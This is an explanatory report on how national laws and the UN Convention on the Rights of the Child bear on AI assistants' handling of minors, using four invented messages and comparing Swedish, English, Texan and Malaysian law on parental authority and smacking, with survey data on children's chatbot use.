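# Which country's law on parents and children should a global AI assistant follow?

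## What does an assistant decide when it protects a child, and why does national law matter?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, are general-purpose systems that answer people in conversation. Their makers offer much the same product to families in many countries, but those countries disagree about whether parents, the child or the state should decide for a child. They differ on physical punishment, medical care, religion, gender and how much a child may keep secret from the people raising them. The same reply can therefore be sound in one country and wrong in another.

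Suppose a 15-year-old girl asks an assistant whether a doctor will tell her mother if she requests the contraceptive pill. She doesn't say where she lives, and the assistant doesn't ask. It replies that the doctor can keep the matter confidential as long as she understands the treatment, and suggests that she book an appointment. That is broadly right in England but misleading in Texas, where a clinic will normally want a parent's consent before prescribing the pill.

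An assistant's protective stance, meaning how it acts to keep a child safe, consists of four decisions. It decides which facts and warnings to give the minor, and whether to urge the child to talk to an adult. It decides what to advise a parent who asks for help with a child, and what to keep private, including from a parent who pays for the account. Finally, it decides whom to alert, if anyone, when a conversation suggests danger. The alert could go to a parent, the police or a child-protection service. In practice the company sends it, since the model can do little more than flag the conversation.

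The decisions constrain one another. An assistant cannot honestly tell a girl that her words are private if its system writes to her father about them. And a child who expects an alert may never mention the thing that would trigger it. The company makes most of these decisions in advance, through training, written rules and product settings, and the model applies them to each message.

### Who can instruct an assistant, and how little it knows

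Several parties shape each reply. The developer trains the model and writes the general rules for its behaviour. The operator offers the model to users in a product and adds instructions. The operator may be the developer itself or another company, such as the maker of a homework app, that pays to use the model. The user types the message that the model answers.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's own instructions come first, then those of "developers", the businesses that build on its models (called operators here), and then those of users. Operators and users can override many of the defaults, but not all. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to follow their instructions except those in categories that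 call for refusal or a safer partial answer, such as requests for instructions on self-harm. Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

Neither parents nor governments have a rank in that order. If a product lets a parent link an account to the child's, the parent acts through the settings the company offers. A parent without a linked account has no say in the conversation, even in a country whose law gives parents nearly complete authority over their children. Governments have to influence the company from outside.

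All of these parties rely on a system that may know very little about the person typing. Most terms of service set a minimum age of 13, and many providers rely mainly on the age a user declares at sign-up, according to Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*. Many younger children use chatbots anyway. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports survey results from Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, in which nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or an AI companion. The group's census, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), puts chatbot use in that age group at 58%. It also notes that a person can use ChatGPT without signing up, and therefore without declaring an age.

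Age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, is spreading. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports figures from the British regulator Ofcom showing that popular online services had asked 51% of their users aged 8 to 17 to prove their age, up from 41% before new child-safety duties took effect. A company can usually guess a user's country from the internet connection, but VPN software can make the user appear to be somewhere else. According to the same research, a quarter of British children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months.

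Family circumstances are even harder to determine. An assistant cannot check whether a message "from a father" comes from one, whether the parents live together, or whether the parent is the one endangering the child. It may not even be able to tell who will read the reply. Common Sense Media found that 26% of American children who use AI do so on a shared family device and 44% on a school computer or tablet.

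### What minors ask

This matters mainly because children often ask assistants personal questions, although homework and entertainment are still the main uses. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, and 86% of them used AI in some form. Of those users, 57% had sought information or advice about their health or body, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. The share who had asked about health was 42% among users aged 9 to 12 and 75% among those aged 16 and 17. For health questions, 73% of the whole sample would still go first to a trusted adult and 12% to a chatbot, though 27% of daily users would go first to a chatbot.

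Two other American surveys give lower numbers for emotional matters. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. Part of the gap arises because Pew counted all teenagers, while Common Sense Media counted only those who use AI. As a share of all children, Common Sense Media's 37% becomes about 32%. Wording probably accounts for much of the rest, since a teenager can tell a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend without thinking of it as emotional support. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, found that nearly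 three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, but the 5,500 students it surveyed attended schools enrolled in its own programmes, so they may not be typical.

Much of this happens without parents knowing. In RAND's survey, 63% of the young people who took mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Pew found that 64% of teenagers use chatbots, but only about half of parents think their teenager does.

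Outside the United States the pattern is similar but the levels vary. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for the country's online safety regulator. Among those who had used an assistant or an AI companion, 33% had asked what to do in a situation, 33% had asked about their physical health, 20% had asked about their mental health and 12% had shared secrets. The children joined from an online panel through a parent, which may have led some to under-report. EU Kids Online (2026), a research network that surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries, found only 15% using generative AI for advice on physical health and fitness or to share worries and get support. That survey asked about the past month, while the American census asked whether children had ever done so, so the gap between the two figures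 overstates the difference in behaviour. EU Kids Online (2026) later published the survey's full findings, which covered 19 countries. It reported that around two-thirds of children regularly use AI tools and warned that European averages can hide large national differences.

The evidence for the places discussed below is uneven, with surveys from Britain and Sweden but only individual accounts from Texas and Malaysia. In Britain, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) found that 11% of children aged 8 to 17 use AI as someone to talk to or as a friend. The Decoder, reporting a British survey by the online safety charity Internet Matters, adds that 23% of the children who use chatbots have asked them for advice and that 40% have no concerns about following it. Swedish children who have asked AI for advice asked mostly about schoolwork, fact-checking,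 or health, wellbeing and exercise, according to Verian and Telenor's *Barnundersökning 2026* (2026). In a story carried by KJZZ, a 15-year-old in Round Rock, Texas, said he had asked ChatGPT again and again before a chemistry test whether he would be OK. In The Star's *Chatbot comforts but is it enough?* (2025), a 16-year-old in Johor Baru, Malaysia, describes talking to ChatGPT about her exam worries and her frustrations with other people.

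Children also bring assistants problems more serious than exam nerves. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports American survey findings that many young people turn to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, some of them sexual. Herbert and colleagues found that teenagers who are gay, bisexual or still working out their sexuality were more likely than others to share personal or sensitive information with an AI tool, including about their sexuality. The four decisions matter most in these conversations, which are also where national laws differ most.

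### Four messages from four places

Four invented messages make the disagreements concrete.

- Message 1: a father asks how hard he may smack his six-year-old.
- Message 2: a girl of 14 writes that her father hit her with a belt.
- Message 3: a pupil of 15 wants to use a new name and new pronouns at school without the parents knowing.
- Message 4: a boy of 15 no longer believes in his family's religion and asks whether he must attend worship.

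Each of the four messages is sent from Sweden, England, Texas and Malaysia, which makes sixteen cases. We use England and Texas rather than the United Kingdom and the United States because much family law is made at that level. In Malaysia, Muslims and non-Muslims come under different family law, so even a user's exact location may not be enough to determine which law applies.

Each message involves a different decision. Message 1 is about what to advise a parent. Message 2 is about whom to alert, since the obvious choice is a parent, who may be the one who held the belt. Message 3 is about privacy, because the pupil has asked for something to be kept secret from the people who are usually legally responsible for the child's care. Message 4 looks like a plain request for information, and in some places it is one.

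### Three ways law bears on an assistant

"The law" can touch these conversations in three quite different ways, and arguments about AI and children often slide from one to another.

Some laws bind the company that provides the assistant. Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* summarises a recent example. From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer minors chatbots that, among other things, encourage them to keep secrets or to avoid asking parents and other trusted adults for help. Fines run up to $25,000 per violation. Companies must also block the listed features for anyone whose age they have not verified. A law like this directly affects how an assistant protects children, but it can be hard to interpret. For example, if a pupil has already decided to keep something from their parents, the company must work out whether an assistant that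 helps with the plan "encourages" a secret.

Other laws bind the family. A statute on corporal punishment, meaning physical force used to punish a child, governs what a father may do to his son, and the father is liable if he breaks it. It does not, on its own, dictate what a software company writes. A law that allows smacking therefore does not require an assistant to coach a parent in how to do it, and a law that forbids smacking does not by itself stop an assistant from explaining the ban. Any such duty on the assistant would have to come from a second law that does bind the company, or from an argument about what a responsible company ought to do.

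Often, though, the law is only a fact that the user needs to know. The girl asking about the pill needed to know what a clinic near her would do. An assistant that gets this wrong has usually broken no law, but it has still failed her. One rule can have two of these roles at once. A ban on hitting children binds the father in Message 2, and it is also information that may change what his daughter does next.

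A company faces a direct conflict of laws only when two laws that bind it make incompatible demands about the same user at the same time. This is rarer than the variety of national rules suggests. Suppose Country A requires companies to notify a parent within one day when a user under 16 mentions self-harm, and Country B allows three days. A company that always notifies the parent within a day obeys both. Now suppose Country B instead forbids any message to a parent unless the child agrees. A 15-year-old from A is at boarding school in B, and both countries apply their law to her. If she mentions self-harm and does not agree to a message, the company must break one of the two laws.

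The conflict disappears if any of these conditions is missing. If one child lives in A and another in B, the company can follow each country's rule, provided it knows which child is which. If B allows silence but doesn't require it, the company can notify the parent without breaking either country's law. Even when the laws merely differ, a company that applies the strictest rule everywhere in effect lets one country legislate for children in all the others. It is also not always clear which rule is strictest. A duty to notify parents quickly is strict from the parents' point of view, but a teenager who wanted to talk in confidence would consider a ban on notifying parents the stricter protection.

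## How do the Convention and US law divide authority between parent, child and state?

Two bodies of law dominate the international argument over who decides for a child: the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and the constitutional law of the United States. The Convention has 196 parties. The United States is the only eligible state that has not joined, and it is home to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The texts and cases only partly support campaigners' frequent claim that the two are opposites, with the Convention on the side of children and US law on the side of parents.

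### What the Convention requires

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention in November 1989 after a decade of negotiation. The full text, in UNICEF's *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), covers everyone under 18 unless the law that applies to the child sets an earlier age of majority.

Under Article 18 of the Convention, parents have the "primary responsibility" for bringing up a child, and the state must help them do it. Under Article 5, governments must respect the right and duty of parents to give a child direction and guidance in using the child's own rights. That guidance has to be consistent with the child's evolving capacities, which means that parental direction gives way to the child's own judgement as the child matures. A parent would therefore decide nearly everything for a four-year-old and much less for a 15-year-old, but the Convention sets no ages for this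 change.

Article 12 gives children who can form a view the right to express it in all matters that affect them. Adults must give that view weight according to the child's age and maturity, but the article does not give the child the right to decide. A judge choosing which parent a ten-year-old will live with must let the child speak, directly or through a representative, and may still rule against the child's wishes.

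Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" when courts, welfare institutions, officials and legislatures act. The word "a" allows other considerations to outweigh the child's interests. For adoption, the drafters used a stronger phrase, "the paramount consideration". Article 3 does not list parents among its decision-makers, but Article 18 says the child's best interests "will be their basic concern".

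The Convention deals with information and privacy, which matter most to an assistant, in separate articles. Article 13 gives the child freedom to seek and receive information of all kinds, in any medium and across borders. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals. Article 17 requires states to ensure that children have access to material from varied sources, especially material that promotes their wellbeing and health, and to encourage guidelines against harmful content. The wording also fits a chatbot, although the drafters were thinking of books and broadcasters.

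Article 16 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a child's "privacy, family, home or correspondence". A daughter could cite it against a father who reads her messages, and the whole family could cite it against a social worker who arrives without good reason. Whether the father's reading is "arbitrary" presumably depends on her age and what he has reason to fear.

Article 19 requires the state to protect children from abuse, neglect and "all forms of physical or mental violence" while in their parents' care. Its measures should include ways to report and investigate mistreatment and, where appropriate, to involve the courts. Under Article 9, the state can separate a child from unwilling parents only when the competent authorities, subject to court review, determine that separation is necessary for the child's best interests.

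Under the Convention, the 15-year-old who asked whether a doctor would tell her mother about the pill has a right to health information, to a hearing and to some privacy. Her parents may guide her, and the state must act if someone is abusing her. These rules don't settle whether the clinic needs her mother's consent. One country could let patients consent to treatment at 14 and another at 17, and both could defend their rule as a fair reading of "evolving capacities". A company that promised to follow the Convention everywhere would still have to choose which answer to give her.

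### What ratification does

A state that ratifies the Convention accepts a duty under international law to bring its own law and practice into line. It must report on its progress to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, a body of 18 independent experts, within two years and every five years after that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2015), the Committee questions governments about these reports and publishes observations and suggestions. It also issues "general comments" on how to read the treaty, including one that treats Article 19 as a ban on all corporal punishment and another on the digital environment. It cannot fine a government or strike down a statute. Fifty states have accepted a further protocol that lets children bring complaints to the Committee, but the Committee cannot enforce its findings on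 those complaints either.

The Convention's legal effect within a country depends on that country's constitution. Sweden made the Convention part of its domestic law in 2020, so Swedish courts can apply it directly. The United Kingdom ratified it in 1991, but Parliament has never made it part of English law. A girl in England therefore cannot normally win a case on Article 16 alone, though judges may consult it when a statute is unclear. Malaysia joined in 1995 with reservations, which are statements that exclude or limit particular articles. It later withdrew some, but not the one on Article 14, which protects a child's freedom of religion.

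In all these countries, the Convention binds the state, not the companies that operate there. An AI company can breach a national privacy statute that implements Article 16, but not the article itself. Without such a statute, the Convention gives a child no claim against the company. Under separate UN principles, businesses should respect human rights, but those principles are not legally binding.

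### Why the United States signed but never ratified

The Reagan administration proposed the original text of several of the Convention's articles, taking some of it from the US Constitution. Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the UN, signed the treaty for the Clinton administration in February 1995. Ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and no president has asked for it. The Congressional Research Service attributes Clinton's decision not to ask to opposition from key members of Congress, including Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee. George W. Bush opposed the treaty. The Obama administration supported its goals and put it under review.

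Opponents of the Convention argue that parents, who know and love their child, should decide how to educate and discipline that child, and that the Convention gives officials a standing reason to second-guess them. David Smolin, an American law professor, complained that the language of Article 5 seems to reduce parents to giving advice. Opponents can also quote a supporter of the Convention, Geraldine Van Bueren, who took part in the drafting. She has said that the best-interests standard gives decision-makers authority to substitute their own decisions for those of the child or the parents.

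Supporters answer that the Convention repeatedly affirms the parents' role and was meant to protect children from abuse and government intrusion, not from their families. They have the stronger argument about ordinary upbringing, because nothing in the treaty forbids home schooling or gives a child a general right to overrule a parent. Opponents are right on the narrower point that the Convention gives children rights that an official may have to weigh against what the parents want.

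Federalism is the second objection. The states write most American law on families, schools and medical care, but the federal government makes treaties, and the Constitution makes ratified treaties part of the supreme law of the land. Michael Farris, a lawyer who campaigns for parental rights, argues that ratification would therefore shift family law from the states to the federal government. Supporters reply that the Senate can attach conditions to ratification. When it consented to a general treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it declared that the treaty's main provisions could not be enforced in court without further legislation. A similar declaration would work here too, but it would not stop a later Congress from passing such legislation. Since *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to carry out a treaty with laws that might otherwise be beyond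 its powers.

Opponents also say that ratification would surrender sovereignty by letting the UN decide what is best for American children. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the Committee can only publish its opinion. But the Committee can broaden its interpretation of the treaty after governments have signed. The Convention never mentions corporal punishment, yet the Committee now tells every member state that it must ban it. A government can refuse, as several have, but the Committee will then repeat the criticism in each round of reporting. Some opponents add that the treaty achieves little anyway, and point out that China and Sudan belong to it.

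Supporters also argue that American law already generally meets the Convention's standards, though many states still allow life imprisonment without the possibility of release for crimes committed under 18, which Article 37 forbids. This argument also weakens the case for joining, since a treaty the country already obeys would change little for American children. The remaining benefit supporters see is diplomatic, because the US would have more credibility when it presses other governments on children's rights.

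### The Supreme Court's cases

The US Constitution does not mention parents or children. The Supreme Court has based parental rights on the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from depriving a person of "liberty" without due process of law.

The US Supreme Court began protecting parents' authority over education in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923). Nebraska had banned teaching foreign languages to children who had not finished eighth grade, and it convicted Robert Meyer, a teacher, for teaching a ten-year-old to read German. The Court overturned the conviction, holding that liberty includes a teacher's right to teach and parents' right to hire him. Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), it struck down an Oregon law that required nearly all children aged 8 to 16 to attend public schools. The justices wrote that the child "is not the mere creature of the State". They held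 that the state could require schooling and inspect private schools, but could not take away parents' choice of school.

In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a state may restrict a parent's or guardian's control to protect a child's welfare, even when the adult acts from religious conviction. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, was the guardian of her nine-year-old niece and had taken her to offer religious magazines on the street in the evening. The Court upheld Prince's conviction under child labour law.

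*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) instead favored the parents. Amish parents had taken their children out of school after eighth grade, at 14 and 15, although state law required attendance until 16. The Court held that the parents' religious freedom, together with their interest in directing their children's upbringing, outweighed the state's interest in another year or two of school. It relied heavily on the long history of the Amish as a self-sufficient community, so other families have found the ruling hard to use. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted. His dissent comes closer to Article 12 than any other opinion in these cases.

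In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered whether Georgia parents could place a child in a state mental hospital without a court hearing. The justices accepted that the child had an interest in not being locked up needlessly, but held that review by a neutral decision-maker, who could be a doctor on the hospital's staff, was enough. They reasoned that the law could presume parents act in their child's best interests, and that the existence of some abusive parents was no reason to drop that presumption for the rest.

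*Troxel v. Granville* (2000) is the leading modern case. A Washington statute let anyone ask a court for visits with a child, and a judge could order them whenever they served the child's best interests. Tommie Granville would let her daughters see their paternal grandparents, but less often than the grandparents wanted, and a judge ordered more visits. The Supreme Court ruled for her six to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Texas Proposition 15, Parental Rights Amendment (2025)*, called the parents' interest "perhaps the oldest of the fundamental liberty interests" the Court recognises. She wrote for only four of the nine justices. They did not say how strong a reason a state needs to override a fit parent, but they agreed that a judge must give special weight to such a parent's decision and cannot override it just because the judge thinks another choice would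 be better. This differs from a system in which officials start from the child's best interests.

Unlike these cases, which concern what the state may do to parents, *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned what it must do for a child. Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him, and a caseworker had noted the injuries, but they left him at home. When Joshua was four, his father beat him again, causing permanent brain damage. The Court held that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights, because the due process clause restrains the government's own conduct and does not oblige it to protect people from private violence unless it has taken them into custody. A state may still create such a duty in its own law. Nine months later, the UN adopted Article 19, which imposes on governments the duty that Joshua's lawyers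 had asked the Court to recognise.

Lower courts have also limited the parental right. A California school gave children aged seven to ten a psychological survey that included sexual questions. In *Fields v. Palmdale School District* (2005), a federal appeals court held that parents have no due process right to control the information a public school makes available to its pupils (Network for Public Health Law, *Impact of State Parental Rights Legislation on Delivery of School Health Services*, 2026). The Supreme Court has since given parents with religious objections a right to notice and a chance to opt out.

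Like the Convention, these rulings restrain governments. If an AI assistant tells a boy in Texas something his father dislikes, the father cannot sue the company under *Troxel*. The rulings affect the company indirectly, by limiting the laws states can impose on it. A statute that barred every company from telling parents what a child had said would invite a constitutional challenge. The Court's decision in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, as summarised by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, suggests that the challenge would be serious.

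### State parental-rights laws and Texas Proposition 15

Many parents and legislators think these precedents are too vague and depend too much on who the judges are, so they have sought firmer protection in statutes. Ballotpedia's *Parents' Bill of Rights in education* counts 26 states with a statewide parents' bill of rights as of November 2025. The Network for Public Health Law also lists 26 states, but it counts laws that affect health care in schools, so the two lists may not include the same states.

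The broader statutes open with a general principle. Indiana's says that a government body may not substantially burden a parent's fundamental right to direct a child's upbringing unless it is pursuing a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and governments often fail it. The advocacy group ParentalRights.org offers legislators a *Model Parents' Bill of Rights* that uses the same test. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, Arizona's version requires a compelling interest "of the highest order".

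The more detailed rules mostly concern schools. Parents may inspect teaching materials and records, withdraw a child from some lessons, and receive notice of health services or refuse them. Texas gives parents access to all of a school district's written records about their child, including counselling and psychological records. A school employee there who encourages a child to withhold information from a parent can face discipline, as in Arizona and North Carolina. This is the rule that matters for the pupil with the new name in Message 3. It applies to the school counsellor, but the assistant on the pupil's phone is not a school employee.

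Some clauses are less clearly limited to government. Arizona law protects parental rights from interference by the state "or other institution". The wording doesn't settle whether a software company is an institution, but a parent's lawyer could argue that it is.

Most of these laws make exceptions for abuse. New Hampshire's statute does not authorise a parent to abuse or neglect a child, and it does not require schools to disclose what a pupil told a counsellor or nurse if the pupil could reasonably expect the conversation to be privileged. Louisiana schools may withhold health and counselling records while the authorities are investigating the parent. In Kentucky, a school may withhold information from parents only if a reasonably prudent person would expect disclosure to lead to abuse or neglect. The Network for Public Health Law, which is critical of these laws, expects that school nurses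 will not often be able to meet this standard. It also reports that some Florida districts began to require parental consent before a nurse could give first aid.

Texas went further and amended its constitution. On 4 November 2025 voters approved Proposition 15 with 69.87% of the vote, according to the certified count on Ballotpedia. The new section affirms that a parent has "the responsibility to nurture and protect the parent's child" and a corresponding fundamental right "to exercise care, custody, and control" of the child, including decisions about upbringing. Texas was the first state to adopt such an amendment, according to *The Political Context of the 2025 Parental Rights Amendment in Texas* (2026). Colorado voters rejected a similar one in 1996, with 57.7% against.

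Supporters mainly argued that the amendment would make parents' rights more lasting. Jeremy Newman of the Texas Home School Coalition said that rights found only in case law could disappear under bad judges. Ana-María Rodríguez Ramos, a Democratic state representative, asked where the child's voice would be heard. The San Antonio Express-News feared that a parent's right might override the state's power to intervene in suspected abuse, while the Dallas Morning News saw no new excuse for abuse in the text. True Texas Project opposed the amendment because it holds that God gave parents their authority, and that the state can take away a right it appears to confer.

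It is hard to tell how much the amendment changes. The legislature removed a strict scrutiny test from the first draft before the vote, so Texas judges must apply a fundamental right with no stated test or exceptions. They will probably read it alongside the state's existing child-protection laws, because the sentence that grants the right also gives parents a duty to protect their child.

The movement has not won everywhere. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2249* records that the governor vetoed a 2026 bill that would have required parental consent before school staff helped a child socially transition, or live as another gender. In November 2026, Washington state voted on whether to restore the 2024 version of its parents' bill of rights, which covered medical and counselling records before legislators narrowed it. KNKX's *Latest results for the 3 initiatives on every Washington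 voter's ballot* (2026) reports that supporters said schools should not withhold information from parents, while critics feared that at-risk pupils would stop seeking help. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA ballot results* shows 52.8% voting against in the election-night count.

Some campaigners want a national rule, and members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a Parental Rights Amendment to the US Constitution since 2008. A 2009 version attracted 141 co-sponsors in the House. The amendment would give parents a fundamental right to direct their child's upbringing, education and care. A government could infringe that right only by showing an interest "of the highest order" that it could not serve in another way. Many backers want the amendment partly as a barrier against the Convention. Backers say the state could still rescue abused children, but First Focus Campaign for Children, an advocacy group,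 answers that the test would put protections for children at risk. Some home-schooling advocates also oppose the amendment because it would make family law a federal matter, which is also their objection to the Convention. Congress has never sent the amendment to the states for ratification.

### How far apart the two systems are

The Convention and American law agree about ordinary family life. Both give parents the main responsibility for bringing up a child and expect the state not to intervene without good reason. Neither treats abuse as part of a parent's authority. Both require a fair procedure before officials remove a child. Article 9 of the Convention provides for review by a court, and the Supreme Court held in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) that a state must have clear and convincing evidence before it permanently ends a parent's rights. An assistant that tells the girl in Message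 2 how to reach a child-protection service does not violate the principles of either system.

The Convention and US law differ over which rights a child holds. American children have constitutional rights, such as wearing a protest armband to school or having a lawyer when on trial for delinquency, but these are rights against the government. Inside the home, the Constitution mostly leaves children to rely on their parents or on ordinary statutes. The Convention requires the state to give children a hearing, information and privacy, and to take these into account even when the parents object. The state's failure to protect Joshua DeShaney would breach Article 19 in a country that had ratified the Convention, while in the United States any remedy would come from state law. In practice the gap is smaller, because every American state runs a child-protection agency and requires certain professionals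 to report suspected abuse.

Even member states still disagree about the balance between parent and child. The UN General Assembly voted 176 to 4 for *Rights of the child* (2025), a resolution that calls the Convention "the standard" in protecting children's rights. But in *EU Explanation of Vote*, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) complains that two delegations tried to delete a paragraph from a draft resolution on children's rights. The paragraph dealt with how those rights relate to the responsibilities, rights and duties of parents.

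National practice varies more than one might expect from the number of ratifications. The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia have all rejected the Committee's view that the Convention bans every form of corporal punishment. Bangladesh still holds children criminally responsible from age nine. The US Supreme Court cited the Convention in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), when it abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18.

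The Convention also does not explain why England and Texas differ on the contraceptive pill, because the English rule comes from a 1985 court decision, four years before the Convention existed.

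## What should an assistant say about hitting a child?

The father in Message 1 asks how hard he may legally smack his six-year-old, and he probably also wants to know whether smacking works. The legal answer depends on where he is, since Sweden bans smacking and Texas allows it within reason. The effects on the child are the same in either place, so an assistant should describe them the same way everywhere.

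### Where the law allows it

Seventy states ban all corporal punishment of children, including at home, according to End Corporal Punishment, a campaign hosted by the World Health Organization (WHO). Thailand, the Czech Republic and Switzerland joined the list in 2025. Another 25 states have committed to a full ban, and 105 have no current commitment. The bans protect only about 15% of the world's children, largely because several of the most populous countries, including India, China and the United States, have none.

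At the other end, 15 states have no full ban in any setting, whether at home, in school or as a court sentence. They include Malaysia, Singapore, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria. Some have partial bans. Singapore, for example, forbids schools to cane girls but not boys.

The list of countries that ban corporal punishment changes often enough that a model relying on its training data will give some parents an outdated answer. *Tinubu Approves National Child Protection Agency* (Olugbode, 2026) reports that Nigeria's government proposed a total ban in November 2026, covering homes, schools, religious institutions and care facilities. The National Assembly still has to pass the bill. Even if it passes, it may not protect every Nigerian child quickly, since the states took almost two decades to adopt the Child Rights Act of 2003, which the bill would amend.

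The laws also work in different ways. Sweden passed the first ban in 1979 and put it in its Parenthood and Guardianship Code (Vohito and Herbert, 2024, *Progress and delay in achieving universal prohibition and elimination of corporal punishment*). The code is civil law and sets no penalty for a smack. But Sweden had already removed the exemption for parents from its criminal law, so a parent who causes a child pain can face an ordinary assault charge.

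Scotland and Wales changed their criminal law instead. Parents charged with assault there could previously argue that the force was reasonable punishment. Scotland abolished that defence in November 2020 and Wales in March 2022. Neither created a new offence, but a slap that would be an assault on an adult is now also an assault on a child.

England still has the defence of reasonable punishment, but the Children Act 2004 limits it to common assault, the least serious kind. A parent cannot use it against a charge of cruelty, wounding or causing actual bodily harm. Prosecutors' guidance sets the limit at about a temporary reddening of the skin. Within that limit, a court decides whether the punishment was reasonable, taking into account the child's age, what the parent did and how it affected the child.

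Campaigners have tried to end the defence in England and Northern Ireland, the two parts of the United Kingdom that keep it. In 2025 members of Parliament tabled an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to abolish it in England, but the amendment did not pass. The Christian Institute's *NI successfully avoids proposed smacking ban* reports that a similar attempt failed in Northern Ireland. Smacking at home was still legal in both places in July 2026.

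The Texas Penal Code expressly lets a parent use force, short of deadly force, when and to the degree that the parent reasonably believes it necessary to discipline a child. The state's Family Code excludes reasonable discipline from its definition of abuse unless it exposes the child to a substantial risk of harm. Texas also lets school districts use corporal punishment on pupils whose parents have not objected in writing.

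Malaysia has no statute that bans hitting a child at home. Its Penal Code exempts harm that a guardian causes in good faith for the benefit of a child under 12, and school rules let teachers cane boys. But the Child Act 2001 makes it an offence to abuse a child in one's care, and its description of physical injury includes bruises, cuts and burns. These rules apply to both Muslims and non-Muslims, unlike much of Malaysian family law.

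### Why the UN committee reads Article 19 as a ban

In *General Comment No. 8* (2006), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explains why it demands a ban on corporal punishment, which it defines as punishment using any force meant to cause "some degree of pain or discomfort, however light". This includes smacking a child with an open hand, washing a child's mouth out with soap, and making a child stay in an uncomfortable position. Pulling a toddler out of the road does not count, because the parent is protecting the child rather than punishing them.

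The Committee regards hitting a child as violence, and it reads Article 19's phrase "all forms of physical or mental violence" to mean that a state may not permit any level of it. Some governments had argued that moderate punishment could be in a child's best interests, or was part of the guidance that Article 5 leaves to parents. The Committee answers that both provisions must be read consistently with the rest of the Convention, so neither can justify violence. Some parents believe their religion requires physical discipline, but the Committee replies that states may limit religious practice to protect the rights of others.

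The Committee concedes that the drafting records contain no discussion of corporal punishment. It relies on the idea that a human rights treaty is a "living instrument" whose interpretation develops over time. A government that disagrees can accept that Article 19 forbids violence but deny that a light smack is violence. It can also point out that only Sweden and Finland had a ban in the mid-1980s. Most of the states that joined the Convention in its first years can hardly have thought they were promising one. The Committee's stronger argument is about equality. Most countries would treat the same smack as an assault if one adult gave it to another, and children are easier to hurt.

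The Committee wants states to abolish any defence for parents and also to pass an explicit ban, because courts may otherwise follow the old custom and read an exception into the law. Norway's Supreme Court did so in 2005, when it tolerated lighter smacks even though the country had banned corporal punishment in 1987. The legislature removed the exception in 2010.

But the Committee thinks the state should prosecute a parent for smacking only when that is necessary to protect the child from significant harm and is in the child's best interests. It expects trivial cases to stay out of court, as they do between adults, and thinks prosecuting a parent will usually be bad for the child. So an assistant that tells a Swedish father "this is illegal" should not imply that he will go to prison for one slap.

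### What hitting does to children

WHO's *Corporal punishment of children* (2025), a review of existing studies, estimates that 1.2 billion children experience corporal punishment at home each year. The review links physical punishment to worse mental health, slower development, more aggression, poorer school results and damaged relationships with parents. In data from 49 low- and middle-income countries, children who experienced it were about 24% less likely to be developmentally on track. The review concludes that the evidence of risk is "overwhelming" and that no study has found a benefit. WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) repeats the main findings and adds that even mild punishment can escalate.

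*Physical punishment and child outcomes in the UK* (Heilmann, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, provides the most detailed recent evidence from a single country. It uses data from a study that has followed about 19,000 children born between 2000 and 2002. When the children were three, five and seven, interviewers asked the main caregiver, nearly always the mother, how often she smacked the child for being naughty. Across the three interviews, 23% of mothers never reported smacking, and 36% reported it every time.

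The researchers then compared these children's later results with those of children whose mothers never reported smacking. They adjusted for income, the mother's education and mental health, her warmth towards the child, special educational needs and other differences. They had linked records of the exams taken at 16 for 7,559 state school pupils in England. Among these pupils, 48.0% of those whose mothers had reported smacking at all three ages failed to get five passes including English and maths, compared with 42.3% of the others. This gap of 5.7 percentage points is about half the gap between boys and girls. The first group's reading scores at seven were 1.6 points lower, on a test where the typical spread was 18 points. The study found no link between smacking and numeracy at seven, and no significant link with test results at 11.

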